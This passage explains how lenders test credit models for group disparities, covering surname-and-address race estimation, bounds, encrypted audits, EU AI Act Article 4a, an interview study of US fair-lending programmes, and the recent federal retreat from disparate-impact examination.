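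**Shared knowledge platforms** let organisations record what they have learned about fairness problems so that others can look it up. According to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, such a platform could be open, like Wikipedia, or have its entries controlled and verified by a charity or sector regulator. A lender might learn that another organisation's rule about time at an address had excluded recent immigrants, and check its own rules before launch. It would not learn how much outcomes differed between groups in its own lending, or discover a problem that nobody had reported.

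The nearest equivalent today is probably the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020 and collects mostly published reports of harm, including the Apple Card complaint. It contains little of the practical experience that Veale and Binns had in mind. Lenders have good reason to keep that experience private, since claimants could use it against them.

In exploratory analysis, the analyst looks for patterns in the lender's data without any group labels. Veale and Binns suggest unsupervised learning, which sorts records into clusters of similar cases. They also suggest approximating a complex model with a simpler one whose rules people can read. In the earlier example, 140 people failed the rule requiring two years at the same address. Clustering could show that people who move often are nearly always refused. The analyst might suspect that many of them are immigrants and collect group data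 only for a sample of that cluster.

The result is a hypothesis, because the program cannot show that 116 of the 140 people belong to group B. It would also miss a lender that approved group B less often in every cluster. Later research has focused more on training models than on detecting disparities. In 2020, researchers at Google proposed adversarially reweighted learning, which gives more weight to the kinds of cases a model predicts badly. This may help a protected group without identifying it, but the lender could not tell whether it had helped.

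*Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences*, published by the Partnership on AI, argues that collecting more data can introduce or worsen harm to marginalised people and can turn questions of politics and governance into technical ones. A list of applicants by religion or ethnicity would be dangerous if misused. But if a lender collects no such data, the applicants it refuses have no way to show a pattern of discrimination. The objection is a better argument for collecting small samples and deleting them than for not testing.

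### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American lenders and regulators have mostly relied on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that began in research on health disparities. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, taken from the US census, and updates it using the applicant's address. For two groups, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(A | *s*, *g*) = *P*(A | *s*) × *P*(*g* | A) ÷ [*P*(A | *s*) × *P*(*g* | A) + *P*(B | *s*) × *P*(*g* | B)].

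Here *P*(A | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group A, and *P*(*g* | A) is the share of group A's national population that lives in neighbourhood *g*.

Suppose the surname gives even odds between the groups, and the applicant's neighbourhood holds 0.02% of group A nationally and 0.005% of group B. The probability that the applicant belongs to group A is

(0.5 × 0.0002) ÷ (0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.00005) = 80%.

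To see why, suppose 10,000 people in each group have this surname. If they are spread across the country like the rest of their group, an average of two people from group A and 0.5 from group B live in the neighbourhood. If only 10% of people with the surname belonged to group A and 90% to group B, the same address would give a 31% probability of belonging to group A.

The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated. This is not quite true, because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The usual version covers six racial and ethnic categories and gives no information about sex, religion or disability. *Imputing race* notes that researchers have also predicted race from photographs and online behaviour and, more recently, with large language models.

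The CFPB used BISG in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which cost Ally $98 million. Critics asked whether a guess about each borrower's race could support a case of that size.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race to test a version of the method that also uses first names. They assigned each voter to the most probable group. The assignment was correct for 81% of voters, but 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, or 32%, were classified as white. Of the people classified as Black, 22% were white.

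*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG has an overall error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters and often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white. These errors are more serious than random ones because people in affluent neighbourhoods are also more likely to get loans.

### How estimated race distorts the measured gap

An analyst can use BISG probabilities to estimate each group's approval rate in several ways. Thresholding assigns applicants to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%, and drops everyone else. Weighting counts someone who is 70% likely to belong to group A as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. Regression finds the pair of approval rates that best fits the lender's decisions, given every applicant's probabilities.

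*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which inferring applicants' group from their neighbourhood exaggerates the gap in approval rates. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap is 40 percentage points. If every applicant is assigned to the group that makes up more than 50% of their neighbourhood's applicants, the measured gap is 100 points.

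Suppose a different lender ignores the neighbourhood and openly discriminates, approving 80% of group A and 50% of group B everywhere. The table shows the result each method would give if the analyst knew only each group's share of each neighbourhood.

| | True gap | Threshold | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender decides by neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points | 250 points |
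| Lender decides partly by group | 30 points | 12 points | 5 points | 30 points |

Weighting gives the right answer for the lender that decides by neighbourhood but detects little of the other lender's open discrimination. Regression measures that discrimination exactly but gives an impossible result for the lender that decides by neighbourhood.

Weighting is accurate if race makes no further difference to approval among people with the same surname and address. Regression is accurate if surname and address make no further difference among people of the same race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) considers the first assumption unsound in most fair-lending work, because race is related to approval through many economic differences that names and addresses do not capture. The second assumption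 also fails if approval depends on local incomes, so the paper suggests leaving out the address or adjusting the race probabilities for income.

Chen and colleagues point out that weighting is accurate if a model makes every lending decision and the analyst predicts race from all the model's inputs. But the analyst would need data linking those inputs to race, and the census does not record credit history.

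The studies of real data find errors in both directions:

- Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using only location to estimate race. Thresholds overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%.
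- Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, found that BISG understated the gap in approval rates for small-business loans by 43%. The understatement was greater for traditional lenders than for online ones.
- Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' according to self-reported race, and $3.42 higher according to estimated race.

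In the insurance study, misclassification alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, because it mixes white people into the group labelled Black. But the measured gap grew, because premiums depend on postcode and the method also uses postcode to guess race. The same kind of error occurs when a lender bases its decisions on neighbourhood.

Better methods can reduce the error. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, Fisher and colleagues used a method other than weighting and adjusted the race probabilities to suit the applicants. The typical error in the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black and white applicants fell from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. An error of 10.6 points could make a true AIR of 0.85 look like 0.74 or 0.96. All three researchers work for Stratyfy, which sells software to lenders, so an independent test would be useful.

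### Reporting a range instead of one figure

According to Xin and colleagues, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in 2022 that an analyst generally cannot determine the exact size of a disparity from proxy data. The analyst can instead calculate bounds, which are the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data.

For the lender that approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, the analyst sees 71 approvals among 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 59 among 100 in the poor one. If as many of those approvals as possible went to group A, the approval rates would be 100% for group A and 30% for group B. If as many as possible went to group B, the rates would be 41% for group A and 89% for group B. The true gap could therefore be anything from 70 points in group A's favour to 48 points in group B's.

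A more informative proxy narrows the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group instead of 70%, the bounds for the same lender would be 17 and 37 points, and the analyst could be sure that group B did worse. The range also narrows when approval rates differ very widely between neighbourhoods. For the lender that approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, both bounds are 40 points even when each neighbourhood is only 70% one group.

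Bounds are most useful when the whole range leads to the same decision. For example, a lender that investigates any gap above 10 points should investigate when the bounds are 17 and 37 points. A range that includes zero does not show that the model is fair. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) computes bounds from separate, incomplete datasets and finds that useful estimates are possible even when the datasets conflict.

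Further assumptions also narrow the range, but they may be wrong. The BIRDiE method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This is plausible for a model that never receives surnames, but it could fail where one census category combines communities with very different incomes, such as Indian and Hmong Americans.

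### Audits on encrypted data

Several technology companies have built systems in the spirit of the third-party proposal. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the one at LinkedIn, which knows the race of only about 6% of its American members, from a voluntary survey. One team at the company holds the race data and another holds the results of the product under test:

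1. The fairness team estimates members' race with BISG and combines the estimates with the survey answers. It first changes about 5% of those answers at random, so that nobody can be certain an individual's recorded answer is real.
2. Both teams encrypt the members' identity numbers in a way that lets them match records without revealing who is who.
3. The product team encrypts its results with a method that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers while the results stay encrypted.
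4. The fairness team weights each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group, and adds up the weighted results and the probabilities. It multiplies both totals by the same random number.
5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides one by the other, which cancels the random number.

A lender could use the same steps. Suppose three applicants have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to group B, and the lender approved the first and the last. The probabilities total 0.9 for the approved applicants and 1.4 for all three, so the estimated approval rate for group B is 0.9 divided by 1.4, or 64%. If both totals are multiplied by a random number, such as 7, the product team sees only 6.3 and 9.8, which give the same rate.

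LinkedIn's tests of two ranking systems found no statistically significant disparities. This does not rule out a disparity, because the testing system uses the weighting method, which can hide most of a real gap. Encryption protects the data but does not make the race estimates more accurate. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that BISG's errors can carry through to the results. They also excluded residents of some states because of local privacy laws, and found that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one party.

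Airbnb compares how often hosts accept guests of different races, and Meta checks who sees certain advertisements. Both rely partly on outside organisations, which is closer to what Veale and Binns proposed. Any such system that uses people's own answers also needs them to take part. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people would take part in audits on encrypted data.

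The LinkedIn system would be hard to copy in the EU. The United States has official racial categories and census tables that use them. In Europe, the relevant divisions may be migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent, depending on the country, and governments collect data on them inconsistently. A lender there would mostly have to rely on people's own answers, which again raises the question of whether it is allowed to hold them.

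### Article 4a of the AI Act

Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added in July 2026, partly addresses this problem by letting organisations process special category data to detect and correct bias. The recitals describe this as a substantial public interest, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

Paragraph 1 covers providers of high-risk systems, including a bank that builds its own credit model. They may process the data as far as strictly necessary for the bias checks that Article 10 will require of them from December 2027, and may already do so to prepare. Paragraph 2 covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may process the data when strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Paragraph 2 states that it does not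 oblige anyone to look for bias.

Six conditions apply in both cases:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict, documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
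- The organisation does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why processing the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

A lender testing for ethnic disparities should be able to meet the first condition, because data on synthetic applicants cannot show how a model treated real ones. The words "strictly necessary" probably also limit how much data the lender can collect. If a few thousand applicants would give a precise enough estimate, the lender would struggle to justify recording everyone's ethnicity. The lender also needs to plan for the deletion rule, because it must wait a year or more for repayments before it can test error rates. After deletion, testing each later version of the model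 may require new data.

Article 4a permits lenders to use the data, but applicants can still refuse to provide it. The article also applies only to AI systems and models, so a lender whose traditional scorecard falls outside the AI Act would need another exception, such as explicit consent, to run the same test. The Consumer Credit Directive still bars lenders from using special category data to assess creditworthiness, so they have to keep the test data away from the people and software making decisions. Some firms already restrict internal access to race data for similar reasons.

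### Whether the ban on access blocks third-party audits

The fourth condition appears to rule out the most obvious kind of outside audit, in which a lender collects applicants' ethnicity and sends it to a specialist. The lender could argue that a contractor working only on its instructions is not another party, because the GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes such contractors. But Article 4a uses the phrase "other parties" and does not refer to that definition. Until a court or regulator decides this, it is safer for the specialist to work on the lender's premises and systems, though even that could count as access.

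The ban is much less of a problem if the third party collects the data itself, as in the example of the charity. The lender sends its decisions, which are not special category data in themselves, and receives approval rates for each group, while the ethnic data stay with the charity. The charity is neither a provider nor a deployer, so it cannot rely on Article 4a, but it can ask people for explicit consent under the GDPR. It would have to withhold figures for very small groups, because an approval rate for a group of one reveals that person's ethnicity to anyone who knows the decision. Returning individual ethnic labels for the lender to use in reweighing would go against the spirit of the arrangement.

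Encrypted audits are an intermediate case. In LinkedIn's design, the product team receives race probabilities from another team but cannot decrypt them. No other party is involved because both teams belong to the same company, but two separate organisations using this method would literally be transmitting the data. They could cite *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. But the data would remain personal for the sender, and the condition applies to the sender.

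The ban may matter most when a bank licenses its credit model from a software company. The software company is the provider and will have to examine its data for bias, but it doesn't deal with the bank's applicants. The bank could ask applicants for their ethnicity under paragraph 2, but could not pass the answers to the software company. The bank would have to run the test itself and send back only the results, but Article 4a does not require it to run one.

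## What lenders test in practice and what examiners ask for

EU law still leaves most banks free to decide whether to compare a credit model's results across groups, but American banks have run fair-lending programmes for decades. Outsiders knew little about how these programmes worked, because bank examinations are confidential and lenders rarely publish their test results. *The Fair Lending Model*, by Black and colleagues, describes the programmes using interviews with 35 people who had built, tested, advised on or regulated lending models.

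### How the interview study worked

The researchers contacted more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals. The 35 who took part were 11 engineers, ten outside vendors and advisers, seven lawyers and seven current or former regulators. Several had held more than one role. They came from dozens of unnamed organisations. Each interview lasted up to an hour, and the questions differed by profession. One researcher coded each transcript and a second checked the coding.

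This design is good for finding out what practices exist and why people follow them, but it cannot show how common each one is. Nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator took part, and people at lenders with weak programmes had the most reason to decline. Black and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have left things out or made their employers look better. This makes the many unflattering accounts more believable than the flattering ones.

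The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, so they describe a system that federal regulators have since partly dismantled.

### From risk rating to disparity tests

All the participants who worked at lenders subject to fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. The unit first rates each model's risk, either directly or through a policy it administers. Models that set prices or approve loans get the highest rating because they affect customers directly, and other models get a lighter review.

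Lenders next review the inputs to prevent disparate treatment. Staff check whether any input is a protected characteristic and whether each input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then measure how closely each input correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator had often seen lenders sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. This review catches obvious proxies, but it would miss the earlier combination of phone type and time of application because neither input correlates with sex on its own.

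Only the riskiest models go through a full disparate-impact analysis. Lenders usually calculate adverse impact ratios, standardised mean differences and marginal effects, and check whether the gaps are statistically and practically significant. They mostly estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Participants said a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau white paper on BISG had reassured lenders that they could use it. Black and colleagues think acceptance of the method also did harm by giving lenders a reason not to ask applicants their race, even where the law allows it.

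The tests usually covered only race and sex, although ECOA protects several other characteristics. One engineer said lenders were "not very interested" in testing the rest because regulators seemed satisfied. Testing more groups also makes it harder to find a model that helps all of them, because a change that narrows one group's gap can widen another's.

A lawyer at one lender described a different check. The lender compares the model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past default rate. If the model does not widen the difference between groups, the lender rates the model's fair-lending risk as low.

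This check is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 5% of past borrowers in group A defaulted and 10% in group B, and the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 12%. The old model gives everyone in a group the same estimate. The new model does the same for group A but rates half of group B at 4% and half at 16%, so the lender would refuse half of group B.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
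| Average predicted default rate, group A | 5% | 5% |
| Average predicted default rate, group B | 10% | 10% |
| Group A approved | 100% | 100% |
| Group B approved | 100% | 50% |
| AIR | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Both models match the historical rates exactly, so both pass the check, although the new one refuses half of group B. The refusals may be justified if the new estimates are accurate, but the check cannot show whether they are. It also does not show whether another model would do as well with a smaller gap between the groups. In addition, the historical rates cover only people the lender approved.

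Another lender often skipped statistical testing for models that used normal credit data. Its lawyer explained that the lender was unsure what it would change after a test, partly because the law was so unclear. That is a poor reason not to test, because disparate-impact law exists largely to examine practices that are widely considered normal, such as Duke Power's high-school diploma requirement in *Griggs*.

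### Who decides whether to adopt a fairer model

If the tests show a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model, usually by removing one input at a time. The fair-lending team can recommend an alternative, but executives on the business side decide whether to use it. One engineer said lenders' policies allowed an executive to conclude that the alternative was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. A lawyer at another lender said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions."

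When model-risk and fair-lending staff disagree, it is usually about accuracy. Model-risk staff want to lose as little of it as possible, while fair-lending staff will accept a small loss for a clear reduction in the gap between groups. One common measure of accuracy is the KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) statistic, which shows how well a score separates defaulters from repayers. An adviser recalled modellers whose baseline model had a KS of 0.50 and who refused to consider alternatives at 0.48 or 0.49. A KS of 0.50 means that, at the best cut-off, the shares of defaulters and repayers refused differ by 50 percentage points. For example, the model might refuse 70% of defaulters and 20% of repayers. At 0.49, it might refuse 69% of defaulters and the same share of repayers.

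A loss of that size could still cost a large lender significant money, so the refusal is not absurd. But the modellers in this account were defending a score rather than a profit forecast.

When a lender wants to launch a model despite a disparate impact, its staff often write a justification for the regulator. An adviser said the document lists the model's variables, its performance, the test results and any viable alternatives, with the reasons for adopting or rejecting each alternative. Lenders might argue that the disparity reflects real differences in default risk, that an alternative would reduce profit, or that the whole industry uses the same inputs.

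One engineer and former regulator thought many institutions mainly wanted to put on "a credible performance" of searching for alternative models. A written record of the search is still useful, but an examiner cannot tell from a list of rejected models whether a better search would have found one worth adopting.

Some lenders did much more. At one, engineers trained as many alternative models as a fixed budget allowed and used demographic data only to compare the finished models, which the lawyers approved. Another used adversarial debiasing, which its engineer found far more effective than removing inputs. Without detailed federal guidance, lenders could try these methods or do only the minimum.

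### The wall between model builders and fair-lending staff

Banks commonly divide risk management into "lines of defence". The first line builds and uses a model, and the second line checks it. In fair lending, only the second line sees customers' known or estimated race, so the lender can say that nobody who built the model had this information. Lenders regard this as protection against a claim of disparate treatment.

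At some lenders, the people who built the models could not see the test results. If a model failed, the second line told them to change it, and they had to guess which change might help, submit another version and wait. One lawyer said it took a lot of time to explain a complex model to a separate team well enough for them to test it, and an adviser thought the arrangement required two complete modelling teams.

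The arrangement made more sense for scorecards with a dozen inputs, because the second line could read the list and suggest which one to remove. When a model has hundreds of decision trees, the people who understand it best may not see how it affects each group. An engineer who wanted fairness to be part of model development made almost no progress persuading the second line, and gave this as one reason for leaving the company.

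Some lenders have begun to relax the separation. In one version, the first line finishes its most accurate model and formally ends that stage before testing for disparate impact. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic tool that reports some disparity results without revealing anyone's race, and limits how often they can use it.

The limit exists because exact results can reveal individual data. Suppose such a tool reports a gap of 25 percentage points for the invented lender, which approved 480 of 600 applicants from group A and 220 of 400 from group B. A modeller changes one refusal to an approval and runs the tool again. If the gap falls to 24.75 points, the applicant is listed in group B. If it rises to 25.17 points, the applicant is listed in group A. By repeating this with each applicant's decision, the modeller could learn every applicant's group.

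Rounding the gap to the nearest whole point would prevent this trick, since both results would appear as 25. A limit on runs also stops modellers from adjusting a model until the gap disappears on one set of applicants, an improvement that might not last. But the limit makes a thorough search harder, since one may need to compare thousands of models. A lender could let the second line run that search automatically and return only the best few candidates.

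Black and colleagues think lenders are more cautious about newer methods than the law requires. But regulators had accepted the old methods and had not clearly approved the newer ones, so a lender's lawyer had little reason to risk using them.

### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Participants said that routine examinations influenced their testing more than the threat of a private lawsuit did. The lawyer whose lender compared predictions with past defaults said the company documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam".

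Financial regulators can send examiners to a lender whether or not anyone suspects discrimination, ask for its models and data, and direct it to correct a weakness. If the lender doesn't, they can begin enforcement proceedings. Examining without a complaint is unusual in American discrimination law. The EEOC, which enforces that law in employment, almost always waits for a worker to complain.

The finding is plausible because an examiner can ask for all of a lender's decisions, while a refused applicant knows only about their own. Lenders also know that examiners will come back, but they may never be sued over a particular model.

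The interviews cannot separate the effect of examinations from the effect of the law behind them. Examiners could demand disparate-impact tests partly because lenders were liable for disparate impact. The same lawyer said the lender would not do the review without "the fair lending legal risk". One adviser had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would not start unless someone required it. The contrast between lending and insurance suggests that regulation matters, but it does not show which part matters most.

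If an examiner accepted a test for race and sex, or a search that removed one input at a time, the lender had little reason to go further. The public could not see what examiners had accepted, so neither researchers nor applicants could object.

### What examiners asked for until early 2025

Federal examiners were becoming more demanding about complex models before the policy changed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, had assigned staff skilled in analysing these models to support fair-lending examinations, according to *OCC Taking Closer Look at Banks, Fair Lending* (Ivey, 2024).

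Alix (2025), in *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*, quotes Leslie Sowers, a lawyer at Husch Blackwell, on what examiners wanted from banks that used AI in underwriting. Examiners asked whether the bank was testing the model's actual outcomes, strongly recommended testing if it was not, and suggested that the bank needed to justify any difference between groups. A bank that found a disparate impact would try to identify the variable responsible, then decide whether it had a legitimate business reason to keep the variable or could reduce its effect.

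In January 2025, the CFPB reported in *Supervisory Highlights* that its examiners had reviewed scoring models at credit card and car lenders and used open-source debiasing software to build alternatives. Some of these appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well as the lenders' models. The agency directed lenders to test their models and look for less discriminatory ones.

Unlike a private claimant, an examiner has the lender's data and can use it to search for fairer models. But the CFPB did not name the lenders, and no court reviewed its conclusion, so the findings are better evidence of what examiners expected than of how often such models exist.

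### The federal withdrawal

The CFPB made the first change in a memo, where it said it would not pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues conclude that this essentially ended the CFPB's review of potential disparate impact, more than a year before the change to Regulation B took effect.

In July 2025 the OCC instructed its examiners to stop examining banks of any size for disparate impact, citing the executive order of April 2025. It also crossed out the relevant passages in its examination handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023). The old text is still visible, so a later Comptroller could restore it quickly.

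The instruction also bars examiners from reviewing a bank's own analysis of disparate-impact risk or its procedures for assessing that risk, according to Banking Dive, a trade news site. A bank could therefore drop every part of the process that participants described in *The Fair Lending Model* except the input review, and an OCC examiner would have no basis for objecting. The OCC said at the time that it would still assess fair-lending risk, search mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment and act on any it found.

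The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, made a similar change in August. The Federal Reserve had not announced one by early September 2025, Alix reported.

Regulation B still contained the effects test for the next year, until July 2026, but examiners at two of the three main banking agencies no longer checked whether banks met it.

The three agencies then replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a bad model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin announcing the change, rescinds the main 2011 guidance. It also rescinds a 1997 OCC bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance as well as financial soundness.

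The new guidance still covers development, testing, validation and monitoring, but the OCC says banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. It still applies to credit models made of decision trees, which are neither generative nor agentic.

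The guidance's definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule refusing anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years could fall outside the guidance if the bank adopted it without any analysis, even if the rule caused the whole gap between groups. Lenders that follow the guidance should therefore test the final decision as well as the score.

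Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported that OCC and FDIC examiners are also to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. Much of fair-lending supervision consisted of asking for processes and documents, because discrimination harms applicants and seldom threatens a bank's finances.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title comes from a recent executive order, and the framework uses the term for the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence, not only for systems more capable than people. The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

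The agency says it aims to help examiners identify issues specific to AI and adapt their work to the consequences of each use. It says that AI, with adequate controls, can help banks serve customers faster, detect fraud, lower costs and expand access to financial services. The framework has 16 components, from privacy to internal audit. AI adds to existing risks, such as credit and compliance risk, so examiners should not treat it as a separate category of risk.

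Credit decisions are first in the framework's list of uses, but a footnote limits its importance for most lending models. The April guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and the OCC describes the new framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The framework would matter most for a bank that used a language model to read applications or an agent to approve them.

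The compliance component of the OCC's framework starts from the principle that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's law-firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The component warns that a complex or opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation, and suggests that a bank consider compliance from the system's design to its retirement. How broad, rigorous, frequent and independent testing should be may depend on how material the use is. The data component mentions representativeness, so an examiner could ask whether the training data included enough people from each group.

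An examiner could use these points to ask good questions about a lending model, but they are general, and Morrison Foerster's account of the compliance component doesn't mention any fair-lending law or measure of disparity. Because of the July 2025 instruction, an examiner who relied on the testing component to request approval rates by race would also have to show that the request concerned disparate treatment.

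The OCC's framework for bank examiners is not binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI or risk management.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on November 23. The group said the framework does not address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group also objected that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

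The criticism about unexplained refusals is partly right. The framework recognises that AI can make outcomes harder to explain, and Regulation B already requires lenders to give specific reasons. But borrowers have no assurance that anyone will check whether those reasons are accurate. In a report published the week before, Better Markets also called for independent audits of lending models, which would protect borrowers more than another right to an explanation.

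The complaint about inconsistency also has some basis. The framework's guidance to examiners states that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet its governance component states that a board may establish one. The complaint about responsibility is less convincing as a description of the text, since the same component states that boards and senior managers "may" name accountable executives. However, that wording is much weaker than a statement that directors are responsible.

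### Whether lenders have cut back their testing

If examinations were the main reason for testing, lenders should have begun to test less after July 2025. There is little evidence so far on whether they have, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. The two testing companies suing over the 2026 rule say that lenders have reduced their testing.

A lawyer and an adviser gave a different account in September 2025, before the rule. Richard Andreano, who leads the mortgage banking group at the law firm Ballard Spahr, told Alix that banks were generally keeping their fair-lending policies. Mark Wuchte of the advisory firm Baker Tilly expected some banks to test less rigorously but most to continue. Both work for firms that advise banks on fair lending, and neither gave figures.

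Both accounts could be true. A bank can keep its fair-lending team and its written policy while fully testing fewer models, searching less thoroughly for alternatives or cancelling an outside contract, and nobody outside the bank would notice.

Banks that continue testing do so partly because states can still bring cases, and borrowers can still sue over the effects of mortgage models under the Fair Housing Act. Wuchte also warned that a lawsuit could damage a bank's reputation even if the bank wins. Sowers pointed out that examiners under a later administration could review what banks did during this period.

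ECOA generally allows five years for a lawsuit, so an applicant denied credit in December 2026 could sue until December 2031, almost three years after the next presidential term begins. Relying on the 2026 rule should protect the lender against some disparate-impact claims, but it would not excuse disparate treatment. Old test results could help the lender show that it had looked for proxies.

A lawyer in the interview study said that testing without a legal mandate can also add to a lender's legal risk. Regulation B makes the results of some voluntary self-tests privileged, but the official commentary excludes analysis of existing loan files, which is how lenders usually calculate an adverse impact ratio. A lender can ask its lawyers to commission the work and claim attorney-client privilege, though it may have to give up that privilege to use the results in its own defence. When examiners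 expected tests, a lender that did none faced a difficult examination. Without that pressure, a lender that makes no mortgages and operates mainly in states with weak laws may decide that it is safer not to test.
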